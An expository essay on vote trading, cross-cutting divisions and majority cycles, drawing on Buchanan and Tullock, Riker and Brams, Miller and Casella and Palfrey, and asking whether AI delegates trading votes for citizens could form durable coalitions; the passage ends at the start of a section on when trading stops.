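# Vote trading by AI agents across many issues, and whether it can produce a durable coalition

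## Cross-cutting divisions, vote trading and AI delegates

Vote trading, or logrolling, means giving support on an issue one cares less about in return for support on an issue one cares about more. Legislators do this often, but ordinary citizens mostly can't because there are too many of them, they vote seldom and in secret, and nobody could keep track of who had promised what. AI agents that bargain for individual people might remove some of these obstacles. People who agree about taxes and disagree about immigration could then trade over dozens of issues at once. It is unclear whether such trading would unite a divided public in one lasting coalition or only produce a series of short-lived ones.

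### Majority voting on several issues

*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a survey of the theory, describes a simple model in which a group votes yes or no on each of several proposals, and a proposal passes if more than half of the votes favour it. Each voter attaches a value to each proposal, positive if they want it and negative if they oppose it. The size of that value is the intensity of the preference. A voter's payoff is the sum of the values of the proposals that pass. This assumes separable preferences, meaning that a voter's view of one proposal does not depend on what happens to the others. The model does not cover, for example, someone who wants a new railway only if the fuel tax also goes up.

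If everyone votes sincerely on each proposal separately, the result, called the issue-by-issue outcome, reflects which side each voter is on but not how much they care. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) saw this as a serious defect of majority rule in *The Calculus of Consent*, the book that set off the modern literature on vote trading. A voter who passionately opposes a measure counts the same as one who mildly favors it, though both could be better off if the first gave the second something for his vote. They illustrated the idea with farmers voting on road repairs, and noted that trading changes the result only where the minority cares more than the majority.

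Vote trades can be explicit, with one promise exchanged for another, or implicit. In an implicit trade, a party or drafter combines several measures into a package deal that voters accept or reject as a whole, and each voter puts up with the parts they dislike to get the part they want.

### Why a permanent majority is supposed to be unlikely

Cross-cutting cleavages are political divisions that split people along different lines, so that allies on one issue are opponents on another. For example, religion and social class cut across each other if each religion has members in several classes. They would reinforce each other if everyone of one religion also belonged to the same class.

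Suppose two issues each have a 60 per cent majority. If the same people make up both majorities, the other 40 per cent lose twice. If a person's view on one issue gives no clue to their view on the other, 36 per cent win twice, 48 per cent win once, and only 16 per cent lose twice. Over ten such issues, about one person in ten thousand would lose every time. Cross-cutting spreads the losses among more people but doesn't reduce the total, because the average voter gets their way 60 per cent of the time in both cases, as Miller (1992) points out in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*.

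James Madison made an early version of the argument in *The Federalist 10* (1787), defending the proposed US Constitution. He feared a majority with a common motive to oppress everyone else, and thought a large republic protected against it in two ways. A majority is less likely to share such a motive when there are more interests in play. If it does share one, its members will have trouble discovering their own strength and acting together, partly because distrust grows with the number of people who must agree. Some modern evidence supports the first point. In *Are Europeans ready for a more democratic European Union?*, Hale and Koenig-Archibugi used opinion surveys to measure how far policy views cut across one another, and found more cross-cutting in the EU as a whole than in nearly all of its member states.

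Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict*, note that even when divisions cross-cut, a majority made up of several factions may shut out the rest indefinitely. In their formal model of three factions, more cross-cutting sometimes leaves the excluded faction angrier, because that faction can agree with a rival on one issue and still be very far from the governing coalition on the other.

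Madison's first protection also has a gap, because a majority can form without any common motive if its members trade votes. When divisions reinforce each other completely, the same people win on every issue and need nothing from the losers. But when divisions cross-cut, almost everyone is in the minority on some issue and has votes on others that they would give up for enough in return. Political scientists call a majority formed by such trades a coalition of minorities. Miller's 1992 paper gives the conditions for two blocs and two issues: the blocs are in the minority on different issues, each is in the majority on the other issue, each cares more about the issue on which it is outnumbered, and together they make a majority.

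The condition about intensity matters because no such coalition can succeed if the people who are on the winning side of one issue and the losing side of the other care at least as much, on the whole, about the issue they are winning. Adding issues makes it more likely that a profitable trade exists somewhere among them, but a trade that overturns the majority on *every* issue becomes rather unlikely when most of the majorities are large.

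The divisions that protect against a permanent majority would also be the basis for vote trading. Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, noticed that the patterns of preference that are supposed to keep democracies stable are much the same ones that make majority decisions unstable. He thought this instability might help explain why democracies last. If no majority is safe, today's losers have a reason to keep taking part, since vote trading or a split in the winning side may let them win later. Easy bargaining over many issues could make majorities change faster. It could also end this turnover by allowing a single coalition to form across the divisions, with a concession for each member.

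### Three blocs and three proposals

A small example shows the difficulty. Three regions of equal size, A, B and C, each want a public works project that the other two would have to help pay for. Each region gains 5 if its own project passes and loses 2 for each other project that passes.

| What passes | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the issue-by-issue outcome) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
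| Only A's proposal | 5 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| A's and B's proposals (A and B trade) | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| All three proposals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the blocs vote on each proposal separately, every proposal fails by two blocs to one. The divisions are cross-cutting because each proposal isolates a different bloc. For example, B and C are allies against A's project, but A and C are allies against B's. The standard measure of cross-cutting is the share of all pairs who are on the same side of one issue and on opposite sides of another, which is two thirds for any two of these proposals.

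A and B can do better by voting for each other's projects. Each then ends up with 3, while C, which is not part of the deal, loses 4. A loss that a deal imposes on outsiders is called an external cost. Such costs are common in vote trading because a change in the law applies to everybody. Here A and B together gain more than C loses, but that depends on the values chosen. If each bloc's own project were worth 3 instead of 5, A and B would still trade, for a gain of 1 each, and C would still lose 4.

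The example also shows how much the outcome depends on the intensity of voters' preferences. A third of the voters want neither A's project nor B's, two thirds want exactly one, and nobody wants both. The trade can win a majority only if more than three quarters of the voters who want one project care more about getting it than about stopping the other, as all of them do in this example.

The last row is a comprehensive package, with something for every bloc. It has the highest total, and every bloc prefers it to the issue-by-issue outcome. But A and B have a reason to drop C's project and split the gains between themselves, because each would then get 3 instead of 1.

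### Reneging and outbidding

Suppose A and B agree to trade votes, and A's project comes up first. B keeps its promise and the project passes. When B's project comes up, A gets 3 by keeping its promise and 5 by reneging, which means breaking a promise after the other side has kept its part.

Whether a voter gains by breaking a trade depends on whether others can see and punish it. Buchanan and Tullock observed that the secret ballot in a referendum prevents anyone else from checking whether a voter has kept a commitment. Trades are easier to enforce in a legislature, where members usually vote openly and deal with each other again. Weingast and Marshall (1988) argue in *The Industrial Organization of Congress* that legislative institutions themselves serve to enforce bargains among members. In a review of coalition theory, Humphreys (2008) treats the kinds of commitment players can make as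 a key to understanding coalitions in general.

Outbidding is a different threat, in which someone splits a coalition by offering some of its members a better deal. Before any vote, C, which stands to lose 4, offers to vote for A's project if A will vote against B's. A would get 5 instead of 3, and C would lose 2 instead of 4. If A accepts, B loses its partner, but A has not taken B's vote and then refused to vote for B's project in return.

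In both cases only A's project passes and the payoffs are 5, −2 and −2, but the remedies differ. An enforceable contract prevents reneging. It helps against outbidding only after both sides have signed, and only for the votes it covers, so C can bid before the signing or wait for next year's proposals. A's new arrangement with C does not last either. B can offer to trade votes with C on their own two projects, which gives each of them 3 and costs A 4. A then has a reason to offer one of them a better deal. A new majority can overturn any outcome in this example, which theorists call a majority cycle.

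A durable coalition has to survive both threats over many decisions. It can collapse because its members cheat, even if they never get a better offer, and honest members can still leave when the deal runs out.

### What AI delegates would change

A principal is the person or group an agent acts for, and an AI delegate is an AI agent that bargains or votes for one principal. The idea is no longer far-fetched. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* mentions reports that JPMorgan is using an AI system to replace the human advisers who guide its shareholder votes for $7 trillion of client assets. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that deliberate on their users' behalf.

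*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers and taken from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, proposes an AI proxy that would learn a citizen's views, ask when it was unsure, and perhaps vote for them. Ballots could then carry hundreds of items. In the most radical version, which Schneier and Sanders present as speculation, millions of proxies would debate and vote on laws in one enormous legislature. They note that elected representatives can negotiate and trade while individual voters cannot, and they hope that a fuller picture of what people want would lead to more stable policies. Miller's work gives a reason to doubt this stability, at least if the proxies trade votes, because more issues and more cross-cutting divisions create more openings for new majorities.

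Delegates would mainly change how much effort a deal takes. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, divides the cost of coordination into finding the right partners, negotiating terms and enforcing what was agreed, and expects AI to reduce all three. In vote trading, someone first has to find the trades. Three yes-or-no proposals have eight possible outcomes and twenty have more than a million, far too many to compare by hand. Someone then has to draft a deal specifying exactly who supports what, and when, and later check that everybody voted as promised. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance among the tasks that such agents could do at very low marginal cost. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes using such agents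 for bargaining across society as a whole.

Some evidence suggests that AI delegates are good at finding deals. In the negotiation games of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people preferred an AI that only gave advice, but they earned the most when an AI delegate acted for them, because it kept proposing trades that benefited some players and hurt none. Even players who did not use the delegate received better offers. These results are encouraging for bargaining in general, but they are weaker evidence about votes, where a deal between two voters can leave a third much worse off.

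Trading also requires a delegate to know how much its principal cares about each issue compared with the others, whereas a sincere vote on one proposal requires knowing only which side the principal is on. If A's project were worth 1 to A, but A's delegate believed it was worth 5, the delegate would make the trade with B and leave A with a loss of 1.

Easy checking discourages reneging, one of the two threats to a coalition, provided that someone can see the delegates' votes and that breaking a promise is penalized. Easy searching helps A and B find each other, but it also helps C find the offer that will separate them. Madison counted on the members of a dangerous majority having trouble discovering their own strength. Delegates could remove that difficulty, but the people shut out of the majority would also have delegates to search for offers that could split it.

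## One hundred farmers and their roads: Buchanan and Tullock's model

Buchanan and Tullock based their argument about vote trading on an example about road repairs. Tullock published the first version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in December 1959, and Buchanan and Tullock (1962) expanded it into chapter 10 of *The Calculus of Consent*, "Simple Majority Voting."

In the story, a township has one hundred farmers with similar farms. State highways run through it, but the farmers can only reach them by local roads, each of which serves four or five farms. The township pays for repairs with a property tax on everybody, which adjusts automatically to cover the spending. Any farmer can propose repairs to a particular road, and the proposal passes if a majority votes for it.

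Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are twenty roads with five farmers on each, and repairing one road costs $100, or $1 for each of the hundred farmers. If the work is worth $30 to each of the road's five users, the township gets $150 of benefit for $100. But the other ninety-five farmers would be paying a dollar for a road they never use, so the proposal loses by 95 votes to 5. The same happens with every other road, so if farmers vote on each road separately and consider only their own interests, the township never repairs any of them.

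### From Kantians to maximizers

Buchanan and Tullock start with farmers who are less selfish than that. Each one decides how well the township should maintain its roads in general, weighing what he would pay against what he would gain, and then votes on every road as if it were his own. The authors call these voters Kantians, for want of a better word. As a road wears down, more farmers think it has fallen below standard, and a repair passes once the median farmer thinks so. Every road therefore stays at about the median farmer's standard. The authors use this as their benchmark for a more or less correct result, though it isn't fully efficient, because farmers who value roads differently all pay the same tax.

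A farmer can do better by voting for every repair to his own road and against every repair to anyone else's. Buchanan and Tullock call such a farmer a maximizer. One maximizer changes very little, but if all five farmers on a road vote this way, repairs to their road have five guaranteed votes in favour and repairs to every other road have five against. Their road is then kept in better condition than the old standard while the other roads fall below it, and the rest of the township pays most of the cost of their repairs.

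Then the farmers on a second road start maximizing too. The two groups now vote against each other's repairs, which brings both roads back towards the ordinary level, while the Kantians' roads get worse. The obvious solution is for each group to vote for the other's road, and this is the first vote trade in the model. Until now a maximizer could support almost any work on his own road, since he paid only a hundredth of the cost. Now he also has to count his share of the tax for his partners' road. This hardly matters with two roads in the deal, but it matters more as other Kantians get tired of being exploited and start trading too.

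### The coalition of 51

Buchanan and Tullock next take a special case, which they admit is unlikely. Exactly 51 farmers are maximizers, the other 49 are Kantians, and no road serves both. The Kantians never get a repair, yet they pay almost half the cost of the maximizers' repairs. The maximizers keep their own roads in such good condition that every Kantian opposes further work, so each new repair needs all 51 votes. A member of this coalition doesn't have to know what the other members want, only whether the whole bargain, including his share of the tax for all the coalition's roads, leaves him better off. Because the Kantians pay so much of the cost, the coalition's roads get more work than they would if the Kantians' losses counted too.

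This looks like the oppressive majority that Madison feared, but it doesn't last. The 49 stop voting on principle and look for two members of the coalition who will change sides in return for very good maintenance on their own roads. That makes a new majority of 51, which can lose two members in the same way. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a permanent coalition of 51 "could not be considered to be stable". Such a coalition can defeat any smaller group, but not every other possible group of 51.

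They show the same thing with three men in a later chapter, *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*. Each man starts with a third of the total wealth, and any two of them can tax everybody and spend the proceeds on their own roads. The roads don't need the work, which is worth only five sixths of its cost. The first and second men do this and end up with 5/12 each, while the third has nothing. The third then offers the second man 7/12 and would keep 3/12. The first man, who would now get nothing, offers the third 5/12 each. The majority keeps changing, but two men always exploit the other one and waste a sixth of the total. Cash payments would prevent the waste. The man left out stands to lose a third of the total and the other two gain only a sixth between them, so he could pay them to leave the roads alone.

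The coalition of 51 breaks up because some members are offered better terms, not because they renege on a trade. A durable coalition would need something to make its members stay, but the farmers cannot sign contracts covering future votes, and no one punishes a deserter by later voting against his road. Grandjean's *Gordon Tullock on Majority Voting*, a history based on Tullock's papers, describes an unpublished draft in which Tullock observed that a voter who opposes other people's bills will attract votes against his own. The story of the 51 includes no such retaliation. Tullock also believed at the time that bargaining would end majority cycles, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which two farmers can always change sides.

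### Why the township repairs its roads too much

Buchanan and Tullock expect the farmers to make separate, overlapping bargains rather than form a single coalition. The farmers on road A make deals with those on roads B to M, which gives them a majority. The farmers on road M may get their own majority from road A and roads N to Z. Some majority votes to repair each road, so every road gets repaired.

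Each farmer counts only the cost of the roads in his own bargains. In the township of twenty roads, the five farmers on one road need the support of the farmers on ten other roads to reach a majority. Suppose that another $100 of work on a road would be worth $15 to each of its five users. This is a bad investment, since the total benefit is only $75. But a farmer whose bargains cover eleven roads, including his own, would pay $11 for a $15 benefit, so he agrees. Meanwhile, the farmers on the other nine roads have found majorities without him. He votes against their repairs, loses, and pays another $9. The same happens to every farmer in the township, so each pays $20 in total for a $15 benefit.

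No farmer can escape this by himself. If he refuses to trade, most of the other repairs pass anyway, and his own road falls apart. Buchanan and Tullock argued that even sensible farmers who saw where this was heading would hold back only if they trusted each other completely. Everyone would have to be willing to hold back as long as the others did, and to believe that everyone else felt the same way. Buchanan and Tullock found that highly improbable. The farmers could also agree on a formula for deciding when a road needs work, but this is only practical when the proposals are all alike. Buchanan and Tullock thought that no formula could weigh irrigation projects in the West against aid to Israel or the dredging of Baltimore's harbour.

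### The case for trading and the case against it

Vote trading looks wasteful in the township example, but Buchanan and Tullock also saw considerable benefits in it. Without it, selfish farmers would have no usable roads. It can also protect a minority. In their example, a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time might conceivably pass in a national referendum, but it would have no chance in Congress, because the minority's supporters would offer their votes on other measures to anyone willing to oppose it.

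*The Structure of the Models*, the chapter before the township example, shows when majority rule can do without vote trading. Suppose that 51 people favour a measure and 49 oppose it, and that each would accept $100 to give up his preference. Passing the measure creates $5,100 of gains and $4,900 of losses, so the majority's choice is also the better one. If the opponents cared twice as much, the losses would be $9,800 and the majority would be choosing badly. The 49 could prevent this by trading votes, provided that they have votes to offer on something the 51 want more than this measure.

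Buchanan and Tullock objected to trading because a majority only has to satisfy itself. A voter gains from the deals he takes part in, but they estimated that these normally make up only slightly more than half of the traded measures that pass, and the rest go against him. They expected the same result wherever a government spends general taxes on benefits for particular groups. They also predicted high general taxes with many special exemptions. They blamed these losses on a rule that lets a majority impose its decisions without compensating the minority, and thought changing the rule would remove the problem.

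### When a party does the trading

The farmers' trades are explicit. Buchanan and Tullock thought such logrolling was common wherever a fairly small number of people vote openly on one measure after another, as in a legislature. In a mass election, logrolling can only be implicit. The party does the trading when it writes its programme, and a voter may support the party because of one policy while disliking all the others.

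The economist Anthony Downs thought that implicit logrolling was the kind that mattered. As Grandjean recounts, Downs objected in 1961 that citizens do not vote on one road at a time. They elect representatives, who want to be re-elected and will avoid a record of losses. Downs recognised that legislators could form a bloc. If 51 per cent of the members ran the legislature, and each served only the 51 per cent who had elected him, about 26 per cent of the voters would get all the benefits. But the members left out would keep trying to break up the bloc, so he expected either constant instability or a law against favouring particular districts. Tullock replied that the model applied to legislatures but not to elections. Neither man expected the same bloc to stay in charge. AI delegates would make the dispute harder to settle, since they might let millions of citizens make the explicit deals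 that Buchanan and Tullock thought possible only in small groups.

### How large should the required majority be?

A rule that requires more than a simple majority protects outsiders, but it also makes agreement harder to reach. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the book's sixth chapter, Buchanan and Tullock represent this trade-off with two curves. Both depend on how many members of a group must agree before it can act. The first curve shows the external costs a member can expect from decisions that go against him. These costs are highest when any one person can act for the whole group, fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody will consent to being harmed.

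The second curve shows decision costs, the time and effort a member spends reaching agreement. These rise as more people have to agree, and very steeply near unanimity. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. At that point, requiring one more person's consent would add as much in decision costs as it would save in external costs. This calculation does not favour 51 per cent in particular. The best rule also varies with the subject. People would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and would settle for less on more routine government business.

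*The Costs of Decision-Making* explains why the second curve becomes so steep. Under majority rule, if one voter asks for too much, the others can find somebody else. Unanimity requires everyone's agreement, so each voter can demand the entire gain in return for his consent. In some American towns, 20 per cent of the nearby property owners could block a change in how a piece of land was used. Getting the consent of 80 per cent is much easier than getting everybody's, because an owner who holds out may not find enough others to block the change with him. Buchanan and Tullock argue that these decision costs are the only reason a rational person would accept less than unanimity.

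### If AI delegates make agreement cheaper

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning implies that if AI delegates lower decision costs by making each additional person's consent easier to get, the best required majority should go up. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they find that net benefits, leaving decision costs aside, are greatest when everyone has to agree.

Suppose that *q* is the share of voters who must agree, external costs are 100(1 − *q*), and decision costs are *c*/(1 − *q*). These formulas are only an illustration, but they have the right shape, because external costs fall to zero at unanimity and decision costs grow without limit as *q* approaches it. The sum is lowest when 1 − *q* equals the square root of *c*/100. If *c* is 9, the best rule is a 70 per cent majority. If delegates reduce *c* to 1, the best rule is a 90 per cent majority, and the total cost falls from 60 to 20. Further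 reductions in *c* would move the best rule closer to unanimity, but it would never require complete unanimity while *c* is above zero. A saving that is the same under every rule, such as an hour of reading that a delegate spares its principal, would not change the best rule.

Under a unanimity rule, A and B could no longer pass their two projects at C's expense, because C would vote against them. The only outcome that all three blocs prefer to nothing is the comprehensive package, which gives each of them 1. Unanimity doesn't by itself prevent reneging, though, so they would have to adopt the package in a single vote. If they voted on one project at a time, A could wait until its own project and B's had passed, then veto C's and keep 3.

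The weak point in the inference is that delegates may reduce only some of the decision costs. They can find and draft agreements quickly, but they can also hold out with little burden on their principals, and a principal who gains from stubbornness would want a stubborn delegate. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, analyse a game in which one player proposes a deal to two others, who alone know how well they would do without it. Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer them more because they benefit from seeming hard to satisfy. In an experiment, also called *Legislative bargaining with private information*, people did vote "no" to seem hard to satisfy, and agreement was less likely under unanimity than under majority rule. Faster bargaining would not obviously change this, because the problem comes from what the players hide. However, *Unanimity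 versus majority* (2026) describes conditions under which a proposer who is unsure what others will accept is more likely to get a reform approved under unanimity.

### Majority rule and unanimity when voters trade

Charroin and Vanberg (2024) tested the effect of trading more directly in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*. They simulated committees of three or five voters facing up to eighteen proposals, with 10,000 random sets of payoffs for each combination. Voters took turns choosing whichever available deal was best for themselves, ignoring anyone outside it. The table gives average payoffs, where 1 is what voters get under unanimity with no trading.

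| Committee | Majority rule, no trading | Majority rule with trading | Unanimity with trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters, 3 proposals | 2 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| 3 voters, 18 proposals | 2 | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| 5 voters, 9 proposals | 6 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| 5 voters, 18 proposals | 6 | 2.98 | 4.84 |

Trading makes majority rule worse and unanimity better, and the effect grows with the number of proposals. With five voters and eighteen proposals, trading halves the payoff from majority rule. Unanimity has the higher payoff when three voters face at least nine proposals, or five voters face at least twelve. Its payoff also improves relative to majority rule's when deals can cover three proposals instead of two, though larger deals make little further difference. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's view that easy trading strengthens the case for requiring larger majorities.

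However, majority rule *without* trading does best in every row, so a committee that could stop its members from trading would have no reason, based on this simulation, to adopt unanimity. The result depends on how Charroin and Vanberg drew the payoffs. Supporters and opponents of a proposal care equally on average, which suits majority rule best. Buchanan and Tullock were mainly concerned with minorities that care more than the majority, and a ban on trading would do more harm in those cases.

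Real people traded less ruthlessly than the simulated voters. Charroin and Vanberg had 144 people play in groups of three, with three proposals, a chat box and no way to make a promise binding. Under majority rule, groups made about 45 per cent of the predicted deals that raised their total payoff and about 22 per cent of those that lowered it. They also made complicated deals less often. Under unanimity, they made 67 per cent of the predicted deals that covered two proposals and 23 per cent of those that covered three. Some players promised a vote and changed it at the last moment. The players' scruples and their difficulty with complex deals both reduced the harm that trading did under majority rule. AI delegates told to get the most for one principal might have neither limitation, so the simulation could be a better guide to their behaviour than the experiment.

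In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, people choose the voting rule before they know whether they will usually win or lose, and this uncertainty makes them want the protection of a larger required majority. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society whose divisions make permanent coalitions predictable and give one of them a clear advantage from the start. A bloc that expected to win every vote would gain nothing by giving outsiders a veto. If AI delegates did make a durable majority possible, the best time to raise the required majority would be before anyone knew who would belong to that bloc.

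## Three voters and six bills: why profitable trades can hurt everyone and coalitions can be broken

The farmers in Buchanan and Tullock's township kept breaking up one another's majorities, yet Tullock thought that vote trading would make majority rule more stable. A Condorcet winner is an outcome that beats every other outcome in a head-to-head majority vote. Sometimes there isn't one, and a new majority can then overturn any decision. In an appendix to *The Calculus of Consent*, quoted in Casella and Macé's survey, Tullock claimed that vote trading will reach the Condorcet winner if one exists and will keep majority cycles from developing if none does.

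If he was right, AI delegates could trade freely until they reached an outcome that no majority wanted to change, and rivals would be unlikely to break up the coalition behind it by outbidding. Economists and political scientists argued about the two claims through much of the 1960s and 1970s, often using small numerical examples. The first turned out to be false, and the second is true only in a limited sense.

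### Trades that leave everyone worse off

The best-known example comes from *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973). Three voters face six bills, and the table shows what each voter gains or loses if a bill passes.

| Voter | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

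Two of the three voters favour each bill, so without trading all six pass and everyone ends up with 2. Riker and Brams then let pairs of voters trade. They treat a trade as a physical exchange of ballots, which neither side can take back, and assume voters judge it by what would happen if the vote were held immediately afterwards.

Voter 2 dislikes Y more than she likes X, and voter 3 dislikes X more than he likes Y. So voter 2 gives voter 3 her vote on X in return for his vote on Y, and both bills fail. Each trader loses a bill worth 2 and blocks one worth −4. Voters 1 and 2 can then do the same with W and Z, and voters 1 and 3 with T and V.

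| Trade | Bills that still pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 and 3, on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2, on W and Z | T, V | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3, on T and V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade gains both traders 2, but together the trades leave every voter with 0 instead of 2. This happens because each trade also defeats two bills that the third voter wanted, and that voter loses 6. Every voter takes part in two trades and is left out of one, so each gains 2 twice and loses 6 once, for a net loss of 2.

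Voter 1 can't escape by refusing to trade, because voters 2 and 3 could make a second deal with each other, on W and V. Only Z and T would then pass, leaving voters 2 and 3 with 5 each and voter 1 with −8.

The voters end up worse off here because their trades are enforceable. If they could only make promises, and voted on all six bills at once by secret ballot, each would do best by voting sincerely, all six bills would pass, and everyone would keep 2. Unbreakable contracts would stop AI delegates from reneging, but they would also let the delegates complete a series of trades like this one.

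Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society and that systematic trading creates the paradox. Their example supports only the second claim, because even the first trade lowers the total. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can occur even under a unanimity rule, so requiring more votes does not fully prevent it.

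### Only one outcome can be a Condorcet winner

Riker and Brams's example has no Condorcet winner. A short proof shows why, and it applies to any number of voters and proposals as long as preferences are separable.

If an outcome decides a proposal against the wishes of the majority, everyone in that majority prefers the outcome that reverses that decision and leaves the others alone. The new outcome therefore beats the old one, so the old one cannot be a Condorcet winner. This leaves only one possible Condorcet winner, the issue-by-issue outcome, in which the majority gets its way on every proposal. Casella and Macé trace this result to R. E. Park in 1967 and Joseph Kadane in 1972.

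Suppose a majority prefers some package to the issue-by-issue outcome. That outcome was the only possible Condorcet winner, so there is none, and for every possible outcome some majority prefers another. Peter Bernholz, Thomas Schwartz and Nicholas Miller all published work in the 1970s linking vote trading to cycles in this way.

Miller's 1992 paper also shows how to construct the cycle. It starts with the package that beat the issue-by-issue outcome. The group then votes, one at a time, on the proposals where the package goes against the majority, and each time a majority votes to switch the proposal to the result it prefers. After the last switch, the group is back at the issue-by-issue outcome, which loses to the package. A package that overrides the majority on two proposals gives a cycle of three outcomes, and one that overrides it on ten gives a cycle of eleven.

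So a coalition of minorities that can defeat the issue-by-issue outcome can itself be defeated, but such a coalition doesn't always exist. If there are two unrelated issues with a 60 per cent majority on each, 16 per cent of voters lose on both and want to overturn both results. To reach a majority, they need votes from the 48 per cent who lose on only one issue. By Miller's formula, about 71 per cent of that group must care more about the issue they are losing than the one they are winning. If fewer do, a package that reverses both results can't defeat the issue-by-issue outcome.

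### Two voters can overturn a Condorcet winner

Koehler (1975) argued in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* that vote trading and majority cycles require exactly the same preferences. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a trade. Among three voters, any two are a majority, so a trade that benefits both traders has majority support. In a larger group, two voters can exchange ballots and change a result that most of the others wanted to keep.

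Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, give an example with five voters and three proposals, here called P, Q and R.

| Voter | P | Q | R | Total if all pass | Total if only P passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | −7 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −7 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Without trading, all three proposals pass by three votes to two, and this outcome is the Condorcet winner. But voters 2 and 3 can gain by trading votes on P and Q so that both proposals fail, which leaves the other three voters worse off. Voters 4 and 5 respond with a trade that makes P and Q pass again. Finally, voters 1 and 3 trade votes on Q and R, and only P passes.

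Trading stops there because no further exchange would benefit everyone taking part. Yet voters 2, 4 and 5 all prefer the original outcome. Voter 2, who made the first trade, has gone from −2 to −7.

This disproves Tullock's first claim. Casella and Palfrey show that the claim does hold when there are only three voters or only two proposals. Neither condition would apply to delegates trading votes on dozens of issues for millions of people.

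### The cycle among the three blocs

In the example of the three regions and their public works projects, a majority does support the trade. If the blocs vote on each project separately, none passes. Building A's and B's projects together beats building none, because A and B each get 3. Building only A's project beats building both, because A gets 5 instead of 3 and C loses 2 instead of 4. But building none beats building only A's, because B and C would each rather have 0 than −2. After three votes, each won by two blocs to one, the group is back where it started.

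The comprehensive package gives every bloc something, but it is also part of a cycle, so it can win one vote and lose the next. It beats A's project alone, since B and C prefer 1 to −2. A's project alone beats A's and B's together, and that pair beats the comprehensive package, since A and B gain by dropping C's project.

The temptation remains when there are more blocs. Suppose there are eleven, and each gains 5 from its own project and loses 0.4 from each of the others. The comprehensive package is again worth 1 to every bloc. But any six blocs are a majority, and a package of only their projects is worth 3 to each of them.

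Repeated dealings can help hold a coalition together without an enforceable contract. Casella and Macé describe a model by Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden in which the same legislators vote on one another's projects in session after session. If they are patient enough, they keep supporting other members' projects, because they would lose their own in later sessions if they stopped. Legislatures also have rules and committees that can keep a rival package from reaching a vote.

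### Miller's case for unstable majorities

Cycles may help a pluralist democracy, in which many overlapping groups compete, by giving the losers some hope of splitting the winning side. Miller argued this in 1983, although most theorists treated cycles as a defect of majority rule.

His 1992 paper makes part of this argument exact. If one voter is on the majority side in every head-to-head vote between outcomes, the majority ranks the outcomes just as she does. Her ranking has no cycle, so the majority's has none. If a voter loses every comparison, the majority's ranking is the reverse of his, so it has no cycle either. When there is a cycle, therefore, no voter wins or loses every comparison.

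The same reasoning shows why it is hard to build a durable coalition out of people who disagree. The members of a majority can all win every comparison only if they rank the outcomes in the same order. People who trade votes don't, or they would have nothing to trade. Even a good bargain needs something besides the members' preferences to hold them together, such as a contract, a rule or the fear of losing future favours.

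Suppose the majority changes every year, with each pair of blocs taking a turn in power and passing its two projects. Over three years each bloc gains 3 twice and loses 4 once, an average gain of two thirds a year. This is better than having no projects, but worse than the 1 a year from the comprehensive package. If each bloc's own project were worth 3 instead of 5, each bloc would gain 1 twice and lose 4 once, so every bloc would lose an average of two thirds a year despite being in the majority for two of the three years.

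Miller acknowledges a similar point in the later paper, writing that spreading satisfaction evenly may not keep a political system stable unless people are also reasonably satisfied. Turnover protects C from losing 4 every year to a permanent alliance of A and B, but it doesn't ensure that trading benefits anyone in the long run. A durable coalition would do better for everyone only if it were comprehensive, and A and B are tempted to break that kind of coalition.

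The argument also has an empirical weakness. Mackie (2009) recounts in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* that pluralists answered the charge that majorities cycle everywhere by calling the cycles good for democracy. But Grofman and Uhlaner point out in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability* that observers almost never find majority cycles, although theory implies they should be common. If cycles are rare, they can't do much to keep losers hopeful. However, a legislature votes on only a few of the possible packages, so a majority for an untested package could easily go unnoticed. AI delegates that searched all the packages would be much more likely to find it.

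In Miller's account, the losers also need to be free to make offers, and the winners need to be free to accept them. A contract that irrevocably committed a majority's future votes would remove that freedom.

### When trading comes to a stop

Tullock's second claim holds up better than his first. Casella and Palfrey ask whether vote trading can go on forever. They allow groups of any size to trade votes on any number of proposals at once. As in Riker and Brams's model, votes are like physical ballots and traders consider only the immediate result. An allocation of votes is stable when no group can trade votes among its members in a way that benefits all of them.

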